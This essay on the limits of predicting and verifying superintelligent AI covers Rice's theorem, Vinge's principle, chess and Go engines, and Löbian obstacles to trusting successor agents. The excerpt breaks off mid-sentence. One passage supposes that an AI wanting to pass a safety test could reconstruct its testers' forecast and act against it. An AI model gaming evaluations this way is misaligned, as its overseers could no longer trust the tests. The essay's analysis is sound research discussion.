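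A checker can't just consult a list of approved programs. As *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes, anyone can turn a machine into infinitely many others that behave identically, for instance by adding parts that never run. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a short proof of Rice's theorem, which shows that any such checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever send an email. To find out whether some program P will stop, we write a new program that runs P with its access to email switched off and then, if P stops, sends an email. The new program sends an email if and only if P stops, so the checker would tell us whether P stops. Turing showed that no program can do this for every P, so there is no such checker.

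In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) replace the email with an act that harms people and prove that no program can predict, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will do harm.

These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, which implies very little about any particular one. For one program and one yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the correct answer. The difficulty is finding out which, and the theorems don't determine how hard that will be. Consider a program that searches for positive whole numbers with *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is a whole number greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. For more than three centuries nobody knew whether such numbers existed. In the 1990s Andrew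 Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that they don't, so the program will run for ever. The proof was very hard to find, but not because of the halting theorem.

Today's language models are even further from meeting the conditions of these theorems. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so every reply ends if its developers cap the length. The number of possible inputs is also finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> inputs that are a thousand words long. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out testing them all, but nobody will ever have enough computing power to do it.

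Developers can also choose to write programs that are easy to check. Many programming languages can guarantee that programs never make certain mistakes by rejecting any that fail certain tests, including some that would have run well. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests teaching students that, because of Rice's theorem, guarantees of "aligned" behaviour in AI systems "can never be total". That is true of a checker that must handle every possible program, but a developer needs a guarantee only for her own system. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to agents that interact with their surroundings, but that result is also about a whole class of agents. Nobody knows how to write a superintelligence in an easily checked form, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether it is possible.

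The same gap between all cases and one case affects *Dual Computational Horizons*, in which Abhisek Ganguly argues that an agent cannot in general work out how far ahead it can predict. He starts from a standard formula for chaotic systems. If errors grow at a rate λ, the initial error is ε and the largest tolerable error is δ, then forecasts remain useful for a time

*T* = (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε),

where *C* is a constant. If errors double every day, *C* is 1 and we can tolerate an error a thousand times larger than the initial one, this comes to about ten days. To be certain of its own limit, an agent would have to establish that its forecasts stay accurate up to that time from every possible starting point. Ganguly argues, in a sketch and not a full proof, that this is as hard as the halting problem when the agent must be able to do it for any chaotic system. For one familiar system, the agent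 can compare its old forecasts with what happened. Meteorologists know roughly when their forecasts stop being useful because they have kept records, without having proved anything about every possible state of the atmosphere.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list dozens of such limits in a table and mark which have been proved. They count Wolpert's theorems, Rice's theorem and the result of Alfonseca and colleagues as proved. For the unpredictability of superhuman AI, which Yampolskiy had argued for two years earlier, they enter only a qualified yes, with the note "definition of superhuman?"

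### An AI that never sees the forecast

The lamp, Alice's answer and the photon's path all depend on the forecast. If an AI system never receives a forecast about itself, and its behaviour doesn't depend on that forecast in any other way, none of these theorems rules out predicting everything it does.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this point about people in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He writes that arguments from self-reference may show that Bob can't predict himself, but they don't rule out Alice predicting Bob. She needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. For example, a single program can simulate, in about *n*<sup>2.0001</sup> steps, any program that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps on an input of length *n*. Alice mustn't tell Bob the forecast in advance, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. She could also publish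 it encrypted and release the key later, which would prove to everyone that she hadn't changed it.

Aaronson thinks the serious obstacle is physical. Alice may be unable to learn enough about Bob's brain without destroying it. This obstacle doesn't apply to software, because its owners can copy it exactly.

A sealed envelope fails, however, if the AI can work out what is inside. A superintelligence that knew a human forecaster's method and data could reproduce the forecast and do the opposite. Most systems would have no reason to do this most of the time, but an AI that wanted to pass a safety test might, if it could work out what the testers expected it to do. The capability gap would then bring back the problem of self-reference, even though nobody had shown the AI the forecast.

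Aaronson's point about computing power limits this too. The forecaster needs more computing power than the AI uses to predict it by simulation, and the AI needs more than she uses to defeat her the same way, so they can't both succeed. She can also base her forecast on information the AI doesn't have, such as the questions it will face tomorrow.

A laboratory has a good chance of winning this contest because it controls the hardware. It can pause the AI, run an exact copy on the same inputs and seal the copy's output in the envelope. If the software uses no fresh randomness and the inputs are identical, the forecast will be right in every detail, even if nobody in the laboratory understands it. The forecast could fail if people read it and then give the AI different inputs. But the laboratory can only copy a finished system, so this method can't predict a superintelligence that nobody has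 built yet.

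## Predicting and understanding a chess engine stronger than any human

A laboratory can copy a program it has already built, but a novelist who wants to write about a superhuman mind has nothing to copy. Vernor Vinge ran into this early in his career. After his story "Bookworm, Run!" he tried to write something like a sequel, about a human being with artificially amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it. Campbell's letter, which Vinge recalls in a passage reprinted in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (Arbital is an online reference work. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.)

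An author who knows what a genius would say next must already have thought of it. Yudkowsky lists a few ways to cheat. The author can set only puzzles that the character can solve, plant the necessary tool in an earlier chapter, or decree that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds what took the author months. Vinge advised keeping superhumans offstage, or showing them as children, in disguise or senile. These tricks all rely on authors having a control over their stories that forecasters don't have over the future.

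### From fiction to forecasting

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that everyone, not only fiction writers, would soon face an "opaque wall across the future", because machines smarter than people would take over the work of making progress. He still thought he could estimate when this would happen, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

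Vinge also distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is like ours but faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which is better in some way that more speed can't provide. He thought the strong kind was the one worth worrying about. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay from writers and researchers, several of whom objected to the word "unknowable". In his replies Vinge made a milder claim, that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones in a general way, if slowly. He had also begun to find it plausible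 that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to a mailing list, said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

Yudkowsky's version of the argument is about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers, who were much weaker players than Kasparov, therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that could beat him. They still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the odd result that, as a program gets stronger, we become less sure of its moves and more sure of how the game will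 end.

This is Vinge's principle, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* attaches two conditions to it. The game must be too complicated for anyone to play perfectly, and the person predicting must work without a machine's help. (The same article extends the principle to agents that design their own successors, which must approve a design without knowing exactly what it will do.)

You can be surer that Deep Blue will beat you than of which moves it will make, even though chess has no dice and the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. If you give the move you think best a 50 per cent chance, RandomBlue will play it half the time, and the rest of the time it will play something you think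 is worse. So you have the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

An unexpected move by RandomBlue should please you, because it is probably a blunder, but an unexpected move by Deep Blue should worry you, because it probably exploits something you missed. Deep Blue surprised Kasparov in this way in the second game of their 1997 match. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, the computer's sophisticated way of building an advantage and then denying him any counterplay astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly twenty years.

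The rules of chess determine what follows from every move, so a player with unlimited time to think could work through all the possible games. Nobody has that much time, so our uncertainty about the best move is logical uncertainty. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about Stockfish 17, a recent chess engine. A stronger player knows more about the possible games than you do, so you learn a little of what it knows when its move surprises you.

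In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only name the move that looks best, so the guess is the same for both. The belief changes only the weak player's prediction of who will win.

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts a number on that. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

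*E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. The formula doesn't separate wins from draws. Over a hundred games, a score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

Figures for predicting moves are harder to find. The closest comes from an experiment with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, showed four grandmasters a set of positions. Before any teaching, the four chose AlphaZero's move 0, 25, 33 and 38 per cent of the time, an average of 24. The researchers had picked positions where AlphaZero's play was likely to be unfamiliar, so the rate over whole games must be much higher, since many moves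 are recaptures or escapes from check that any club player would find. Still, these grandmasters are among the strongest players in the world, and they usually missed the moves that set AlphaZero apart from them.

An Elo rating is calculated from past games, and the first superintelligence won't have any. Even a well-established rating applies only to the standard game, so we couldn't use it to predict who would win if the engine had to start without its queen.

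### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Yampolskiy's proof extends the argument about Deep Blue to superintelligence in general by arguing that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. The step from predicting to playing is sound for chess, since anyone who can predict the engine's move can also make it. But the contradiction shows only that a person can't predict *all* the decisions, and leaves open how many a person might get right.

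A weaker player could predict a great many of a stronger engine's moves. Even a beginner can predict the strongest engine's move when its king is in check and it has only one legal reply. Suppose that someone predicts 90 per cent of an engine's moves and that the errors fall at random. The chance of predicting all 40 of the engine's moves in a game is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5 per cent. In the other games, someone who played the predicted moves would differ from the engine about four times on average, and one bad mistake can be enough to lose to a strong opponent. So a forecaster could be right nine times in ten and still be a far weaker player than the engine. Yampolskiy rules out only precise and consistent prediction, so his theorem is compatible with very good forecasts.

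Yampolskiy's proof also leaves out tools. A reader of Arbital's article on the principle objects that we could, in theory, run all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict each move exactly. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one position a minute would need some 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its thinking. A second computer could do it in three minutes. A person with a copy of the engine can therefore predict it perfectly, and can also play chess as well as it does. This is consistent with the definition of a superintelligence, which requires it to be smarter than any person but not smarter than a person who has a copy of it. Arbital's condition about machine help avoids the objection, and Yampolskiy's proof needs the same condition.

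Extra time has a similar effect, at least against Vinge's weakly superhuman mind. If a system thought as we do but a million times faster, a person could work through one second of its thinking in about twelve days. An hour of it would take 114 years, so we could check a few of its decisions but not keep up. Extra time may not help at all against a strongly superhuman mind, if Vinge is right to doubt that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight.

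A forecaster also may not need to predict individual decisions. Yampolskiy himself cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. For some rules, there seems to be no way to find the millionth row without computing all the rows before it. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some of these systems become predictable when one ignores the small details and follows only the large-scale pattern. In chess, "White will win" is a description of this coarser kind. The proof doesn't show whether a useful one exists for a given superintelligence.

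Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that our surprise at a system's actions grows in proportion to the gap between its intelligence and ours. RandomBlue is a counterexample, since it constantly surprises us but isn't intelligent. His paper also quotes Arbital's remark that an AI might search possibilities that humans handle badly, and so be unpredictable while doing worse than we would.

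### Beyond the chessboard

Chess is an unusually easy case for anyone who hopes to predict a superintelligence. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into it, and everyone agreed on what counted as achieving it. A chess game has only three possible results, so predicting that the engine will win is informative. The prediction that a system will achieve its goal conveys almost nothing when nobody has determined what that goal is.

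We also know all the rules of chess. An engine may find a move that nobody expected, but it can't make a knight move like a bishop. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* contrasts this with "rich" domains, in which we don't know all the rules and might not recognise a solution if we saw it. Its example is a person in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. That person could know that the blueprint's owner wanted a cool room and still see no reason to think the design would produce one. Arbital counts human psychology among the rich domains, so a superintelligence dealing with people would be working in a domain whose rules we don't fully know.

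Some predictions don't depend on knowing the goal. Yampolskiy repeats a thought experiment from Arbital in which we find a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that its builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. The general claim is that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as energy and materials, so we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its aims.

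In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Nick Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economics to predict some of their behaviour. These are reasonable guesses about systems that seek more resources, but they would be wrong about one that finished its task and stopped.

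Bostrom's more ambitious suggestion was to predict the superintelligence's goal. People will build the first superintelligence, so its values will probably be ones that influential people hold at the time, and there may be fairly few candidates. The system would steer the future towards the state that best satisfies its values, so anyone who knew those values could say roughly where the world would end up, whatever route it took. Bostrom noted that it might still be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value. The prediction also depends on the builders giving the system the values they intend. He allowed that a serious mistake could prevent this, in which case a forecaster would have to predict the mistake too.

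The limits Michael Nielsen describes, by contrast, apply whatever the system's goals are. If relativity is correct, no superintelligence will send a message faster than light. His other example shows that we can discover such limits without knowing anything about future technology. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge had suggested that after the singularity, any goal people could state and objectively measure might be achieved, but he conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain unachievable.

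How much we can trust these limits depends on how well we know the rules. Arbital gives the example of people in the tenth century trying to set an upper bound on the technology of the twentieth. They would have set it much too low. Physicists today have far better grounds for ruling things out, and some of what they rule out, such as copying quantum states, is quite specific. But the better supported a limit is, the less it tends to tell us about daily life. Knowing that a superintelligence can't travel faster than light is little help in predicting what it would do with a hospital or a bank.

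### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

None of this explains why a superhuman player moves as it does. Hayek thought that a machine might explain what a person could not, and researchers can try this with a chess engine. AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves with a search procedure that uses those suggestions to explore continuations. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, and researchers want to know whether those numbers contain ideas that a person could learn.

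Chess networks contain some concepts that people already have. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences with human chess concepts, although the network was trained without any human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

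Schut and her colleagues looked for ideas that people *don't* have. The published version of their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), appeared in the journal *PNAS*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a vector *v*, a list of weights to apply to the network's numbers. To find one, they start from a single position and compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers with continuations it considered and rejected. Let *z*<sup>+</sup> be the network's numbers at some step of the preferred line and *z*<sup>−</sup> its numbers at the same step of a rejected one. They look for a *v* such that

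*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

at every step, so that the weighted total is at least as high when AlphaZero plays well as when it doesn't. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, they reverse the inequality. Many vectors may pass, and the method chooses one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. If the network used only three numbers, and good lines consistently raised the second while the other two varied at random, the vector would put all its weight on the second.

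This produces many candidates, most of them useless. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could help a student, another AI system that didn't have it. They trained the student on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether its play in such positions improved more than after training on random positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Next they compared the network's numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games with those for positions from human games, and dropped any concept that the human games captured just as well. That removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Out of a thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

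One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture with a rook on the king's side of the board and press the attack, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues' best label for the idea is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any label oversimplifies it.

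The researchers taught the grandmasters by example. In the first phase, each player found a continuation for each position in a set, without help. In the second, the player studied AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, the player faced new positions that called for the same concepts. Each score is the percentage of positions in which the player agreed with AlphaZero.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Gain in points |
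|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 | 17 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 | 6 |

All four players improved, and their average rose from 24 per cent to between 46 and 47. If the teaching had done nothing and each player had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all four improving would have been one in sixteen. But the sample is small. The percentages are consistent with about a dozen positions per player in each phase, and if so, the fourth player's gain was one extra position.

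A more serious weakness is that the study had no control group of players. The grandmasters may have learned only that the natural attacking move was usually wrong in this experiment. They may have benefited from practice, or the later positions may have been a little easier for them. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The AI student had a comparison of this kind, and the humans needed one at least as much. The wording in the *PNAS* paper, that the results "suggest an improvement", is appropriately cautious.

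The players' comments indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, which their scores alone can't show. They couldn't have written what they learned as an algorithm, so they would fail Knuth's test. But grandmasters would fail it for most of what they know about chess, and they are still considered to understand the game.

The experiment gives some evidence that a weaker mind can learn something about how a stronger one thinks. It doesn't show how much can be learned, because the grandmasters saw only ideas that had already passed a test of teachability. Many of the vectors that failed were probably not ideas at all, so the 97.6 per cent rejection rate doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond us. The researchers chose four of the world's best players because new concepts might lie just within their reach. An average club player might have learned nothing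 from the same lessons, and a superintelligence could be further from all of us than AlphaZero is from a club player. Even after the teaching, three of the four still disagreed with AlphaZero more often than not.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have unintentionally run a much larger version of this experiment. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A year later the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to an improved version and said that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". Within months AlphaGo Zero, a newer program that had learned without any human games, beat that version by 89 games to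 11. That score corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

Early in 2017 a free engine of the same type became available, and professionals began to study with it. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of their moves had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

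Some Korean players in this study were in the army and had no access to the engine, which made them something like a control group. Shin and colleagues found no significant improvement among them, while their peers outside the army improved. The comparison isn't perfect, because military service may have held the soldiers back in other ways, but it is better evidence that people learned from the machine than anything in the chess study.

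Improvement doesn't prove understanding, because players can copy a strong move without knowing why it is strong, as they did long before computers. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an eighth move that had been gaining popularity, with a respectable record of wins, until the great player Go Seigen called it poor in 1996. It promptly disappeared from professional games. A verdict from AlphaGo could have a similar effect. But Shin and colleagues also found that players made more novel moves after the engines arrived, and that novelty was associated with higher quality. Someone who only copied would struggle to produce good new moves, though a move that is new to human play can still be copied from an engine.

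Ke Jie's "completely wrong" seems too harsh, at least about the opening. Beheim analysed more than 118,000 games between humans, from 1600 to 2024, and found that AI had disrupted the choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. Another study, described in *Hybrid social learning*, replayed three centuries of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Its choices matched the human players' moves more often in more recent games, with a steep rise from 2017. Human players had therefore been moving towards the program's style of play for generations before it existed, which would be hard to explain if that style were wholly alien to ours.

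Beheim gives the Go engine AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185, while no human has reached 3,900. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the best human could expect to score about six points in ten thousand games against it.

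## How a reasoner can trust a successor more capable than itself

The engineers who built AlphaGo Zero couldn't predict its moves, but they could let it play and count the wins, because losing a game of Go does no damage. An AI system that designs its own replacement can't always rely on trials like these. Some of the replacement's decisions may matter a great deal the first time it makes them, so the designer needs an argument for approving it beforehand. By Vinge's principle, the designer can't predict everything the replacement will do, so the argument has to rely on more general facts, such as what the replacement aims at and how it chooses.

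AI theorists call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalised it in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build agents like itself, which in turn build more like themselves, the way one shape of tile repeats across a floor. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than its maker and must still be trustworthy and helpful. People who try to build a superintelligence have the same problem.

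Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started with agents that reason by formal proof. They found that trust fails even when the successor is no cleverer than its parent, because a theorem limits what mathematical theories can prove about themselves.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can code proofs as numbers, so T can express claims about its own proofs. Write □P for "T has a proof of P". It would be reassuring if T could establish, for every sentence P, that

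□P → P,

or in words, that if T proves P, then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this is almost never possible:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P,

where ⊢ means "proves". T can vouch for its own proofs of P only if it can already prove P.

Löb's argument uses Gödel's method to build a sentence S that refers to itself. S means "if T proves S, then P". Assume that T ⊢ □P → P.

1. If T proves S, then T proves "if T proves S, then P", because that is what S means.
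2. If T proves S, then T can also prove that it does, by checking the proof. Together with step 1, this gives T a proof of P.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". So T proves "if T proves S, then P".
5. That sentence is S, so T has now proved S.
6. T can check this proof too, and with step 4 it obtains P.

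Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". A theory that could prove its own consistency could prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1. It could then trivially prove that if it has such a proof, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would therefore prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

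The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), many standard models of knowledge and belief assume that agents accept the consequences of their beliefs, believe that they hold those beliefs, and accept every theorem of logic. If the agents can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows. Adding even the modest assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction then makes the logic inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this problem.

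### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI runs a city's waterworks, and its goal, G, is that the water stays safe to drink. It takes an action only if its theory, T, proves that the action leads to G. It is deciding whether to hand control to a successor that has faster hardware but follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

1. The successor will take an action *b* only if T proves *b* → G, meaning "if *b* happens, the water stays safe".
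2. The parent can't work out which action the successor will choose. It knows only that T will have proved the action safe.
3. To approve the successor, the parent must get from "T proves *b* → G" to "*b* → G", whichever action *b* turns out to be.
4. It therefore needs T ⊢ □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) for every available action *b*.
5. By Löb's theorem, T then proves *b* → G for every available action.

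One available action is to empty a drum of arsenic into the reservoir. If the parent can use T to justify trusting its successor, T also proves that doing so is safe, and the rule lets either machine do it. If T proves only truths, the parent can't complete step 4 and has to reject the successor.

The obstacle would disappear if the parent could learn the successor's choice in advance. It could then look for a proof that this one action, say opening valve 7, keeps the water safe. The obstacle arises because the parent must approve choices it hasn't seen. It would face the same obstacle when deciding whether to leave itself running overnight, since tomorrow it will still be using T. The obstacle therefore doesn't depend on a capability gap, and a cleverer parent would still face it. A successor with a stronger theory would be even harder to approve, because the parent would have to trust everything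 T proves and more.

People seem able to trust reasoning without proving that it is sound. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma last year will use it today without repeating the proof, although her axioms don't entitle her to assume that whatever they prove is true.

In some settings, Löb's theorem creates trust. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, a program that plays a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, and the players can read each other's code. DupocBot searches all proofs up to some length *k* for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough, though one might expect both searches to fail. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, due to Andrew Critch,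 shows that there is then a short enough proof that they cooperate. Each program finds the proof and acts on it, which makes the conclusion true, whereas a proof that arsenic is safe would not make it safe at the waterworks.

Nobody knows in general how long these proofs have to be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs and finding the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

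### A weaker theory for each generation

The parent can approve its successor if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T<sub>0</sub> be Peano arithmetic. Form T<sub>1</sub> by adding to T<sub>0</sub> the axiom "if T<sub>0</sub> proves P, then P" for every sentence P. T<sub>2</sub> adds the same axioms about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A parent that uses T<sub>5</sub> can trust a successor that uses T<sub>4</sub>, because the step it couldn't justify before, from "T<sub>4</sub> proves P" to P, is now one of its axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, since the axioms added to each theory are only about proofs in a weaker one.

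But the parent can have only five generations of descendants. The last has only Peano arithmetic and can't approve a successor with the same system. Starting from T<sub>1,000,000</sub> would postpone this, but an AI that revised its code once a second would use up a million levels in under twelve days. Each generation can also prove less than its maker, although self-improvement is meant to make successors more capable. A successor might be much faster and better informed, but given the same information, it could never certify a design that its maker couldn't have certified in principle.

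Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to avoid the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their work, mentions two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The reply adds a third solution, which replaces truth with a weaker notion of what an agent may assert. It also suggests a simpler approach, letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits.

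*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) doubts that proof is the right model, because AI began to succeed when researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent that proves things about the physical world also has to assume some probability that its observations and memory are reliable, so its proofs are no more trustworthy than a statistical estimate. This was a fair prediction of how AI would develop, since current language models don't prove their answers correct before giving them. But a system that reasons statistically still has to decide whether to trust a successor, which requires sensible probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't done.

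### Betting on unfinished calculations

Ordinary probability theory can't help here, because it assumes that every calculation is already finished. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows from arithmetic, and a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever it follows from. A perfectly consistent reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be just as certain about the digit, even though someone who hadn't looked it up would sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10 per cent.

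In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. They imagine a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10 per cent. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a public list, and the reasoner announces prices at which it must buy or sell.

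The traders are computer programs with limited running time. The number of steps a trader may take on day *n* can grow like *n*², *n*³ or any other fixed power of *n*, but not like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. On day 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is a 31-digit number.

A trader "exploits" the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses don't. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought a share every day. Once the sentence was listed as a theorem, each new share would bring a certain profit of 50 cents, and the trader could lose no more than it had spent before then. The logical induction criterion is that no trader of this limited kind can exploit the market. A reasoner whose prices satisfy it is called a logical inductor.

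Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can do this. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, keeps each within a budget, and combines them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Suitable prices always exist because the rules make traders adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, so a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

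The criterion also implies that a logical inductor learns patterns long before anyone could check them. For example, a program might take a number *n* and always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. If the program takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> days to run, its answer for *n* = 50 would arrive in about three trillion years. Yet once *n* is large enough, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day *n* that the answer for *n* is 0, 1 or 2. If it kept undervaluing these sentences, a trader could buy one cheaply, wait for the program to finish, collect the dollar and repeat the process. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

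When there is no pattern to find, the inductor settles on the right frequency. For example, a list of digits of π might lie further and further out, soon far beyond what any computer could calculate. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the price of a share that pays $1 if a given digit is a 7 approaches 10 cents, as do the prices for the other nine values. If the price stayed at 12 cents, a trader who sold one share on each of a thousand digits would take in $120 and eventually pay out about $100. If it stayed at 8 cents, a trader could profit by buying. To limit its losses, the trader would have to let old bets settle before making many new ones, so making this profit could take a very long time.

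The digits of π are fixed, but a reasoner can still have well-founded probabilities about digits it hasn't computed. The same goes for other computations it can't run, even those of a much more powerful machine. Aaronson's Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, so she needs more computing power than he has. A logical inductor doesn't need to simulate anything in full, but its forecasts may not be very informative. For distant digits of π, it never does better than one chance in ten until it has the resources to compute them.

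### Trusting one's own later beliefs

The sentences in this market can be about the market itself. Take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* will be below 50 cents". If the price that day is 30 cents, the sentence is true and traders should have bought it; if the price is 70 cents, it is false and they should have sold. This is the same problem as the red-or-green machine, with a price instead of a coloured light. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 50 cents so closely that traders, who can read prices only to limited precision, can't tell which side it will fall on. Wolpert's limit still holds, because the inductor can't announce the right answer with certainty, but no efficient trader can find a bias in its probabilities.

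The theorem closest to the problem of successors is about the inductor's own future beliefs. Roughly, for any sentence φ and probability *p*,

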